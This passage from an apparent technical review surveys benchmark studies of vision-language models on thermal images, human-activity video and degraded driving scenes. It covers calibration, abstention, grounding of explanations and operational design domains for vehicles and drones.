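| Count people in road scenes (average error) | 1.7 | 2.8 | Not reported | 1.9 |
| Compare the temperatures of two people | 84% | 61% | 74% | 58% |
| Estimate the temperature at a marked point (average error) | 2.7 °C | 2.9 °C | 1.9 °C | 1.6 °C |
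| Estimate the temperature of a body region (average error) | 2.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.0 °C |

Most recent models identified images as thermal almost perfectly, but they were much worse at counting the people in them. InternVL3, with 8 billion parameters, often answered 11 when it could not determine the count. Humans also miscounted, mostly in crowded scenes where warm figures overlapped. SAM 3, a model that outlines objects and does not converse, had an average error of 2.1, lower than that of any VLM without extra training, although it has under a billion parameters. This is a reason to keep using specialised models to find people.

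A model can score well on the temperature questions without reading the image. Some models occasionally ignored it and returned a fixed value such as 37 °C, normal body temperature. A better-chosen fixed value would be hard to detect. If the skin temperatures in a set of images range from 32 to 36 °C, a model that always answers 34 °C is never off by more than 2 °C, which is about the average error people made on body regions. Guessing is less effective when the question asks for the temperature at given coordinates. On those questions, Gemini 3 Pro was off by 1.9 °C on average and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.5 °C, so the newer model is probably reading the colour scale and not just guessing.

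Questions about a single person have the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro correctly ranked one person's forehead, nose and chest by temperature 61% of the time, compared with 54% for humans. General knowledge may help here, since noses are often cooler than foreheads, but it doesn't help a model decide which of two people has the warmer forehead. On that kind of comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.74 and humans scored 0.84, while several open models did no better than chance.

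Explaining in the prompt what a thermal image is helped models to recognise one, but did little to help them judge temperature. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, helped more. It cut Qwen2.5-VL's counting error from 3.6 to 1.9, close to the human figure, and roughly halved its temperature errors. But the model still compared two people's temperatures correctly only 58% of the time, up from 44%. Its readings were also still one to two degrees out, which Shrivastava and colleagues consider unacceptable for uses such as fever screening. These gains were measured on ThermEval's own tasks, so the model may not do as well with another camera or in other weather.

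### Right answers with weak reasons

The benchmarks ThermEval and *IF-Bench* score only a model's answers, but later researchers also used *IF-Bench* to examine the reasons for those answers. To build *IF-Bench*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) selected 1,166 images from 23 infrared datasets and had a VLM draft 4,628 questions about them. People then discarded or corrected most of the drafts, leaving 680 four-option questions about 499 of the images. One question is which area of the image has the highest thermal activity. Another, which a model can often answer from outlines alone, is whether the scene is a rural road, an urban highway, a suburb or an industrial area.

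Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, gave these questions to 11 general-purpose models and asked each for an explanation and a list of evidence along with its answer. Two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the explanations. An explanation counted as adequately grounded if it met these conditions:

- It scored at least 2 out of 3 for naming an object, its place in the image and a thermal cue.
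- It did not use colour, texture or another visible-light property to support a conclusion about heat.
- For the two categories of question that are directly about heat, it also scored at least 2 out of 3 for using valid thermal evidence.

By this rule, 36.9% of correct answers lacked adequate grounding, averaged across the models. For example, when asked which part of a face was coolest, a small model correctly chose the nose but explained that cooler areas look darker because infrared light penetrates skin more when the skin is cool. This explanation is wrong because a thermal camera records radiation that the skin emits.

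| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with adequate grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64% | 53% |
| InternVL3-1B | 54% | 12% |

Few of the models are close to the average of 36.9%. The five Gemini and GPT models average about 10%, while the six open models, five of which have 3 billion parameters or fewer, average about 60%. A developer running a small model on board a drone or robot should therefore expect far more poorly explained answers than one using a large commercial model.

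The rule can also count reasonable explanations as failures when a question doesn't need heat. The highest failure rate, 49%, was for recognising the type of scene, where models were right 92% of the time. A rural road is still recognisable in infrared, so an explanation that describes its shape is reasonable even if it mentions no temperatures. On questions about heat, the failure rate was only 13% to 16%. The 22% failure rate for counting objects looks fairly safe, but it leaves out wrong answers, and the models got about half of the counting questions wrong.

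### Whether a stated reason reveals what the model used

An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A VLM might choose the nose because noses are usually cool, then generate a sentence about dark pixels that the judges accept. It might also use the heat signal but generate a poor explanation.

Huang and colleagues' repair method shows how loosely an explanation can be tied to an answer. It keeps the answer fixed, uses one set of prompts to criticise the explanation and another to rewrite it, and then selects the best version. In a trial on four small models, the share of correct answers with adequate grounding rose from 87.5% to 93.9%, although the way the models had chosen those answers had not changed. Huang and colleagues describe their measure as grounding at the level of the output. It is useful to a person who has to check a model's reasons, but it can't establish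 what the answer depended on.

Another part of the study gives better evidence. The models received only a photograph-like version of each infrared image, generated by a translation model. Average accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.0%, so a high score on *IF-Bench* is weak evidence that a model reads heat. But GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models in the table each lost five or six points, while some of the smallest models lost none. The stronger models were most likely using information that the translation lost, though this could be fine detail as well as heat.

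### People in thermal video

Robots and home monitors have to interpret movement as well as single images. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction), tested seven VLMs small enough to run on one graphics card. For each of 865 thermal clips, about 15 seconds long, the models chose the action from 20 options. Many of the wrong options were deliberately similar to the right one. Qwen3.6-27B was right on 52.3% of the clips overall, but on only 16.7% of those showing coughing, sneezing or yawning.

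In 51% to 61% of each model's errors, the label was wrong but still belonged to the right broad type of activity. The other errors could make an emergency look like ordinary activity. Models labelled staggering as walking or turning, and pushing or punching as conversation. A robot that receives the label "walking" for a staggering person has no reason to check on them.

Technical adjustments helped only a little. Raising the frame rate from two to five frames a second added about five points, and cropping the picture to the person added about three. False colour did not help. Letting Qwen3.6-27B reason before answering reduced its accuracy by 5.9 points. Some of its written reasoning described the picture as ambiguous but still ended with a specific action.

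Hu and Chen also tested directly whether two models' answers depended on the video, by replacing a clip of an activity with a clip of the same person doing something else. The models then chose the original activity less often, by more than 50 percentage points, so their answers did depend on the video. However, playing the clip backwards or shuffling its segments did not reliably reduce their choice of the right activity. Many of these activities were steady postures such as sitting, for which order hardly matters. Staggering differs from walking mainly in how the body moves over time, so a model that relied on posture would be worse at telling them apart.

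A larger commercial model did better on a narrower task, but its results depended heavily on its instructions. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash as part of a home monitor that their company, Senecta, is developing. On laboratory video of only 32 by 24 pixels, it detected 69% of staged falls by people whose recordings the developers had not used to adjust the system, and it raised no false alarms in 499 clips without a fall. In an occupied room, it detected four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see and again raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life. Two conventional detectors found nearly all the laboratory falls, but in the room they raised 14 and 24 false alarms a day.

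Many of the misses were caused by a cautious sentence in the prompt that told the model not to count a person going out of view as a fall. Without that sentence, detection rose to 83% in the laboratory and to all nine falls in the room, but the model then also reported falls when people lay down on purpose. Identical requests produced different results for 4% of clips.

The model's explanations in this study included the time of each reported fall, which the researchers could check. In 99% of cases, that time was within a second of the actual landing. A model guessing from what usually happens could not do that, so the timing is stronger evidence than a well-worded reason that the reports are grounded in the images. However, the study used nine falls staged by the developers, which are too few to predict how the monitor would perform with frail residents.

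### When a model should decline to answer

Abstention is a model's refusal to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Hu and Chen tested it by asking each question about the 865 clips twice, once with the correct action among the options and once with a wrong action in its place. Both versions also included a "none of these" or "cannot determine" option, with instructions on when to use it. A perfect model would abstain on every question without a correct option and on none of the others.

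| Model | Abstained when no option was correct | Abstained when one was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.7% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 98.5% | 96.8% |

Qwen3.6-27B almost always answered, even when every action offered was wrong. RoboBrain2.5, a model trained for robots, answered only 28 of the 865 answerable questions (3.2%), although it scored 36.8% when it could not abstain. The difference between the two columns matters more than either column alone, and it is small for every model. Some refusals in the right-hand column are justified, since these models get about half of the answerable questions wrong. But a model that abstained mainly when it could not determine the answer would show a much larger difference.

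The explicit instruction affected the two models differently. It made Qwen3.5-4B abstain more often in both versions of the question, but made Qwen3.6-27B answer more often when no option was correct. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction to admit uncertainty will work, and has to measure its effect on the chosen model. A related problem is how much confidence driving models report when the camera image is poor.

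### Attempts to repair the gap

The simplest fix is to make the thermal image look like the pictures the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues used an image-editing model to turn each infrared image into a realistic photograph, then gave the VLM both versions. This improved scores on *IF-Bench* by up to 7% in relative terms without retraining the VLM. However, the editing model may invent details, such as a colour or a texture, that the sensor never recorded.

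Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Thermo-VL*, avoid the translation by building a thermal channel into an existing VLM called Molmo. The model divides both images into small patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. It then combines them patch by patch:

R′ = R + α·ΔR

R represents the patch in the photograph. ΔR is a correction that the model computes from the thermal image, the photograph and the question. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction the model adds to R. When α is close to 0, the model works almost entirely from the photograph.

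On Thushara and colleagues' own yes/no benchmark, Thermo-VL scored 89.0% on questions that need both images, compared with 75.8% for unmodified Molmo. On questions about the thermal image alone, Thermo-VL scored 82.2% and Molmo 81.2%, while an ordinary Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.3%, higher than both. Thermo-VL's improvement is mainly in combining the two images, with little gain in reading the thermal image itself. It also needs the images to line up exactly, and the researchers call it a research prototype that is not ready for safety-critical use.

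*DUALVISION*, by Majeedi, Ruan and colleagues, also combines a photograph with an infrared image, but each patch of the photograph draws only on infrared patches near the same position. They darkened or blurred some of the training photographs, or added artificial fog, so that the model would learn to rely on the infrared image when the photograph was poor. Their test has 500 yes/no questions, each meant to require both images.

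| Model | Clear photograph | Darkest setting | Thickest fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 87% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% | 78% | 66% |
| LLaVA 1.5 as released | 81% | 71% | 71% |
| LLaVA 1.5 with the same training data | 87% | 85% | 79% |
| DualVision | 88% | 87% | 81% |

Most of DualVision's advantage comes from its training data, since standard LLaVA 1.5 scores within about two points of it after the same training. The fog result is also optimistic, because Majeedi and colleagues degraded only the photographs, and real fog with large droplets would degrade the infrared images too.

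The questions about colour raise a further doubt about whether answers are grounded in the images. One asks whether some wheelie bins are green, and DualVision answered correctly from a degraded photograph. A thermal image contains no colour, so the answer must have come from whatever colour survived in the photograph or from the fact that such bins are often green. If no colour survives, a model should abstain, but the yes/no scoring would count that as an error. Claude Opus 4's low score could partly reflect such abstentions.

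T-CLIP, Qazi and colleagues' adaptation of CLIP, adds two small trainable components to it, one for the overall scene and one for the heat of particular objects. On the KAIST road images, it ranked the right caption first for 7.8% of images, up from 0.3%, and in the top 100 for 86%, up from 18%. A VLM wrote the captions from the matching photographs, without the thermal images, and was instructed to infer what would be warm. T-CLIP therefore learned partly from expectations about heat rather than measurements of it. For example, the VLM might describe a moving car as having a hot engine because moving cars usually do.

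*Beyond Omni* (2026) describes the broader approach of training one model on several kinds of sensor data. The model's thermal training covers captioning, recognition, counting and object location, and *IF-Bench* is one of its tests.

### Which current models remain untested

None of the results above covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026. The newest commercial models tested are GPT-5.5, on *IF-Bench*, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on falls. ThermEval includes no GPT or Claude model, and the newest Claude model in any of these tests is Opus 4.

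Newer models may do considerably better. Accuracy in comparing two people's temperatures rose from 57% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, and another gain of that size would raise it above the human score of 84%. But with the same cautious prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 69% of the laboratory falls, while its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, detected 80%.

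## Plausible answers from poor images: driving models and their confidence

Driving models rely mostly on ordinary cameras, so they often work from poor images. A drop in accuracy need not be dangerous if the model's confidence drops with it, because the car can then slow down or give more weight to another sensor. It is dangerous if the model keeps giving plausible answers with high confidence. Several research groups have tested for this, mostly by degrading road images with software and asking models questions about them.

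### What vision-language models do in a driving system

A VLM is least risky when it only describes the scene while other software drives. It may answer a passenger's questions or label recordings for engineers. If it misses a pedestrian, the car can still brake, because the driving software does not depend on the description. But a labeling error can do harm later if engineers use the labels to train the next detector.

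A VLM can also act as the planner. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes two research systems that work this way. DriveVLM first describes the scene and lists the key objects, then analyses how they affect the car, and finally chooses an action and a path. If the first stage leaves a pedestrian off the list, the later stages might still detect the pedestrian because they receive the images as well as the text. In Liao and colleagues' rebuilt version of OpenEMMA, the last stage receives the descriptions and the car's recent motion but not the image, so a pedestrian missing from the descriptions cannot affect the path.

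OpenEMMA outputs a series of future speeds and curvatures (how sharply the path bends), which simple arithmetic turns into positions. Small errors grow quickly in this step. A constant curvature error κ shifts the planned path sideways by about κx²/2 after x metres. At 45 mph, an error of 0.002 per metre, equal to a very gentle bend, shifts the path by 3.6 m within three seconds, about one lane width.

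Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia's 10-billion-parameter VLA, can do all of the driving. Nvidia developed it mainly to reason about a scene and output a path, but it can also answer questions in text. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside ordinary VLMs because Nvidia designed it with production in mind. When a VLA does all of the driving, a perception error changes the car's movement almost at once unless an independent safeguard, such as automatic emergency braking, intervenes.

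### Robustness, calibration and discrimination

A model is robust if its accuracy holds when the image gets worse. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about whether someone is in the road, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

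| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. The example gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 points, where a perfect score would be zero.

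Researchers measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or 71%. A score of 50% means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

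If the car ignored every answer below 80% confidence, it would keep five answers, one of them wrong. The error rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but two right answers would also be discarded.

A second model might get six of ten answers right and report 60% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 50%, and no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. A third model reports 99% confidence on its six correct answers and 95% on its four wrong ones. Its ECE is very poor, at about 39 points, but its AUROC is a perfect 100%. The third model would be more useful in a car, because a developer who had measured this pattern could make the car slow down whenever confidence fell below 97%.

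Developers can often repair poor calibration after training by measuring a model's accuracy at each confidence level and adjusting the reported confidence to match. An adjustment that doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot repair poor discrimination. It also works only in conditions similar to those where the developers measured accuracy.

### Steady accuracy with no image at all

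*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reported an early test of driving VLMs. It introduced DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions and answers about 19,200 road images, and tested 12 models under 15 kinds of corruption, including darkness, fog, rain, motion blur and failed cameras. Most scores hardly changed, which seemed to show remarkable robustness. On perception questions, GPT-4o's score stayed at 35 under corruption, while people's fell from 48 to 38. The graders rewarded written explanations, which people did not supply, so only the changes in score are comparable, not the levels.

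Xie and colleagues then replaced the images with black ones. On multiple-choice perception questions with three options, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Three of the other six VLMs in this comparison also stayed within three points of their original scores, but the remaining three lost between 20 and 37 points.

A model can answer without an image because the question contains clues. Many questions state which camera recorded an object and where it appears in the frame, and a vehicle seen from the front camera is usually travelling straight ahead. In the dataset Xie and colleagues drew their questions from, about 79% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going straight". They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, which removed the easiest shortcut, guessing the most common answer, but left the clues in the wording.

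Steady accuracy in fog is evidence of robustness only if accuracy falls when the image is missing. GPT-4o may have relied little on the images to answer these questions even in clear weather, in which case fog would have had little effect on its accuracy. A blank-image test is easy to run, and without it a model can score well on a benchmark without using the images.

The models could sometimes identify how an image was degraded. When Xie and colleagues asked directly which weather corruption an image contained, GPT-4o was right 57% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 77%. When they instead mentioned the corruption in an ordinary question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points in darkness and 9 in fog. Responses became more uncertain, and some models replied that the image did not allow an answer. The benchmark counts such a reply as an error, although it is often the safer response.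 In a real car, another system would first have to detect the fog and mention it in the prompt.

### Confidence under glare

In October 2026, Mammen and colleagues measured calibration, which Xie and colleagues had not done, in five newer models. They chose models with 10 billion parameters or fewer because a car needs fast answers from modest computing power. They added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion to images from four sets of driving questions.

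Glare reduced performance the most on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about which objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing.

| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | ECE, clean → glare | AUROC, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5% → 55.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7% → 52.1% |
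| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0% → 45.1% | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7% → 55.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6% → 54.9% |

Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B lost almost 13 points of accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 14 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, as such a large error suggests, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, its confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% under glare, so it did not fall when accuracy did.

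Recalibrating the model in clear weather would not solve this. The correction would lower a reported confidence of 92% to about 42%, which matches the model's accuracy on clean images, but under glare only 29.5% of the answers are correct. The car would need a separate correction for glare and a way to tell when to apply it.

The other three corruptions had smaller effects. Fog, for instance, lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by only 1.5 points. DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving questions, became slightly more accurate and better calibrated under every corruption, but its AUROC fell each time. An engineer who checked only accuracy and ECE would miss this decline.

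On DrivingVQA, which uses questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than about two points. AUROC ranged from 49% to 57% across clean and corrupted images, so the models' confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Theory questions depend partly on knowing the rules of the road, so the steady accuracy could reflect that knowledge more than robust vision, and there was no blank-image test to check this. A third dataset, STRIDE-QA, asks for distances and headings. LLaVA-OneVision's AUROC there was 34% on clean images, so its wrong answers usually had higher confidence scores than its right ones.

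Mammen and colleagues calculated these AUROC figures from an uncertainty score, not from the confidence values used for the ECE figures. The score combines the spread of the model's answer probabilities with an estimate of how much the answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. They chose it because language patterns can inflate ordinary confidence. A threshold on ordinary confidence could therefore work better or worse than the table suggests.

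The researchers also tried a repair, Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses a model's internal attention to emphasise the parts of the image that seem relevant. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on DrivingVQA by about seven points with both clean and degraded images, but worsened its calibration and discrimination. It usually adds less than a second to each answer, which is still a long delay for a moving car.

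### Artificial fog and real weather

Artificial corruption can misrepresent real conditions. Real fog hides distant objects far more than near ones, but Mammen and colleagues' fog is a pattern of white haze that does not depend on distance, so it may obscure a nearby car as much as a distant pedestrian. Their glare is a bright patch at a random position, which might cover a car the model needs to detect or only empty sky. The size of any drop in accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the researchers made the images, and carmakers should not treat it as a prediction of performance on the road.

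*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real fog, rain, sleet, snow and low light. Each of its roughly 13,000 test questions comes with a camera image and with lidar and radar data drawn as overhead maps. Some questions ask how well a given sensor records an object (fully, partly or not at all) or which sensor records it best. Others ask for a suitable cautious action or whether a proposed path is safe.

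| Model | How well a sensor records an object | Which sensor is best | Cautious action | Safety of a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19% | 92% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 28% | 99.8% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34% | 44% | 99.8% | 79% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12% | 8% | 99.6% | 42% |

Most models chose the cautious action nearly every time but judged poorly what each sensor could detect. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise uncertainty without understanding where the risk lies. However, the high scores for caution may not show even that the models recognise uncertainty. If the cautious option is nearly always the right one in these questions, a model that picks it regardless of the image will also score close to 100%. On thermal video, one model abstained on almost every question, and this was detectable only from the questions that had a correct option. The equivalent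 check for driving models would be to measure how often they choose to slow down on a clear, empty road.

Bad weather did not consistently lower the scores for judging the sensors. GPT-5 was right 40% of the time in normal weather, 38% in fog and 54% in sleet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better in fog than in normal weather. This is possibly because the correct answers change with the weather. If more objects are hard to detect in sleet, a model that tends to answer "partly" or "not at all" scores higher without reading the image any better.

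The reference answers also favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, because it refined them after two open models had drafted them and before people checked them. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore hard to interpret. Even with this advantage, it scored only 54% on the sensor questions. Alpamayo's 12% is well below the roughly one-third that guessing among three levels would give, so the model probably struggled with the format or with the lidar and radar maps, on which it scored only 6% and 4%.

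Yan and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions, first for normal weather and then for bad weather. Its score rose from 41% to 66% for judging the sensors and from 52% to 99% for judging paths. The large gain on paths may mean that the unsafe paths have a recognisable pattern, because the trained model beat the original by only one or two points on most tasks using DriveBench's artificially dark and foggy images.

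### Planned paths in simulated darkness

Nvidia built Alpamayo mainly to produce driving paths, so a poor score on a French theory test is weak evidence about how it steers. Mammen and colleagues also measured confidence in its text answers, and a path might have a better or worse indicator of uncertainty. Tests of planned paths are more relevant to driving.

Liao and colleagues asked several systems to predict a car's path over the next three seconds from recorded scenes, then counted how often the car would have hit something on that path. They tested each corruption on 5,689 frames from 250 scenes. They rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on the same underlying VLM as their own system, RoboDriveVLM. DriveVLM's code and much of its training data were not public, so the results reflect its method better than the original product. The table shows the average collision rate at three levels of simulated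 darkness.

| System | Clean | Mild | Medium | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM, rebuilt | 0.29% | 0.49% | 0.47% | 0.54% |
| OpenEMMA, rebuilt | 0.58% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras, lidar and radar | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.46% |
| The same, after adaptation | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.32% |

DriveVLM's collision rate nearly doubled in the hardest setting, from roughly 16 frames to 31. Neighbouring frames show almost the same moment, so a few difficult scenes could account for much of the increase. OpenEMMA's rate stayed level, but it was already twice DriveVLM's on clean images. OpenEMMA relies heavily on the car's recent speed and curvature, so its rate may have stayed level for the same reason that GPT-4o's results did on DriveBench, which is that it made little use of the image.

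RoboDriveVLM's result is more surprising. Liao and colleagues darkened only the camera images, since darkness does not affect lidar. The full system still had intact lidar and radar data, and it performed well in mild and medium darkness. In the hardest setting, however, its collision rate more than tripled, to about the same level as the camera-only version's. Evidently the model still depended on the cameras when their images were of little use.

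The adaptation in the last row uses confidence to address this. The system predicts one path from the cameras, one from the lidar and one from all sensors together. It treats the most probable output as the most reliable and trains itself to match it, using 32 sample scenes. This works only if the better path tends to have the higher probability, which is a form of discrimination. The drop from 0.46% to 0.32% suggests that it often did here. However, the samples came from the test data, so the system had already adapted to conditions like those in the test.

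When a model is tested on a recorded scene, the next frame shows the view from where the human driver went, even if the model steers slightly wrong. This means its errors cannot build up as they would on a road, and it cannot recover from a mistake by braking a moment later. The measured collision rate could therefore be too low or too high, and finding out by how much would take a simulator or a test track where the car's decisions change what it records next.

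### Whether larger models perceive more reliably

The most capable public models are much larger than those Mammen and colleagues tested, and some now outperform people on spatial questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about the relative positions of objects in real images, compared with 87% for people. On questions with a distance threshold, such as whether one object is within a set number of centimetres of another, it scored 86% and people scored 71%. These comparisons are rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On the benchmark's simulated images, people outperformed every model that had no extra training.

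Other tests still find weaknesses on tasks that people consider easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 such questions, which cover skills including reading text and tracking objects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models several times each on 544 simple prompts, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual tasks than on text.

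Scattered errors would account for most of the fall to 85.8%. If four answers were each right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right about 89% of the time. The five best models also solved every family at least once. A model with 97% accuracy that interpreted ten frames a second would make an error about every three seconds. Tracking software could compensate for these errors if they stayed scattered, but fog could make them persist for as long as a pedestrian remained faint.

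*Humanity's First Exam* does not test models on degraded road scenes, since its prompts are ordinary text and images. Its results are also changing fast, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months. But carmakers may not be able to use the best models, because a planner needs an answer within a fraction of a second. Across the 18 models, which include smaller and faster ones, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

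## Operating limits: where a system may run and what it does when conditions change

If a model stays about 93% confident under glare, its confidence score won't trigger the car to slow down. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which conditions the system may run in and what it should do when those conditions end. Both decisions are difficult because fog, darkness and smoke don't begin at fixed places or times.

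### What an operational design domain is

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a driving automation system or feature "is specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, from SAE J3016, as quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The conditions can include weather, place, time of day and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. All the conditions have to hold at once, so this vehicle is outside its ODD after sunset, even at 15 mph on a street within its area.

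A system's ODD can differ from the conditions in its training data, in its tests and in customers' use. Suppose a carmaker designs a motorway system for visibility down to 100 m. Its training recordings include fog with 60 m visibility, its track tests went no lower than 150 m, and a customer switches it on at 70 m. Training on the 60 m recordings does not extend the ODD to 60 m. Between 100 and 150 m the system is inside its ODD, but nobody has checked that it works there. The customer is outside the ODD, and unless the software refuses to switch on below 100 m, the limit is only an instruction in the owner's manual.

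A system's training can include conditions outside its approved operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, which the robotaxi company used for training. Waymo's approved ODD in California still excludes driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road.

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a developer intends a system to operate, so it is not evidence that the system works in them. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If developers do not have enough evidence, they may have to narrow the conditions.

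### A fog bank, an unlit stretch and a cloud of smoke

Suppose an ODD permits motorway driving in visibility of 100 m or more, and a car approaches a fog bank with 50 m visibility. The car leaves its ODD when it enters the fog, even though it is still on a permitted road and a weather station 10 km away may be reporting clear air. The car has to slow down before it reaches the fog. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², from 65 to 27 mph takes about 116 m, so a car that starts braking only at the edge of the fog drives too fast for that distance inside it.

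On a clear night, a car may reach a stretch of road where the street lamps have failed. If its operational design domain (ODD) covers only lit roads, the car is outside it, even though its map lists the road as lit. If the ODD covers both day and night, the car is still inside it, but this broader ODD requires more evidence, and the developer should have shown that the car can detect people by headlights alone.

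A drone that flies from clear air into smoke may leave the operational design domain (ODD) of one function while remaining within that of another. Satellite positioning still works in smoke, so the drone can hold its course. Its thermal camera may detect people through fine smoke, while the visible-light cameras it uses to avoid obstacles record almost nothing. The drone could then continue its search and fly into a power line. Its developer needs to set separate limits for navigation, obstacle avoidance and person detection, and the drone has to obey the strictest one that applies to the task. These limits have to be checked against conditions at the drone's location, since the air around the pilot may be clear.

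### Quantities that can set a limit

"Heavy fog" is too vague to serve as an operating limit because people use such terms for very different conditions. US forecasters issue dense fog advisories when visibility falls to a quarter of a mile, about 400 m. German traffic law requires drivers to slow to 50 km/h (31 mph) only when visibility is below 50 m. A car that can safely drive at full speed with 400 m of visibility may have to halve its speed when visibility is below 50 m.

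Visibility in metres is better, but a developer has to convert it into a speed for a particular detector. Suppose a detector needs 20% contrast to find a person who has full contrast in clear air. By Koschmieder's law, and with the WMO's 5% definition of visibility, it can find that person at up to 54% of the visibility distance. The table gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance. The dry-road figures assume a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², and the wet-road figures assume a one-second delay and braking of 5 m/s².

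| Visibility | Detection distance | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 107 m | 79 mph | 63 mph |
| 100 m | 54 m | 54 mph | 42 mph |
| 50 m | 27 m | 36 mph | 27 mph |
| 25 m | 13 m | 24 mph | 17 mph |

These speeds apply in daylight, and headlight glare in fog would lower them. They also depend heavily on the detector, so two cars in the same fog may need different limits. If a detector needs 40% contrast, the wet-road limit at 100 m visibility falls from 42 to about 30 mph.

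A limit for darkness can be set as a minimum illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux. A full moon gives at most about 0.3 lux, while the IIHS crosswalk tests used 10 and 20 lux. The limit should apply to the darkest part of the road, because an average for the whole street can hide a dark gap between two lamps. The Honda's results in the IIHS tests showed that more light does not always help.

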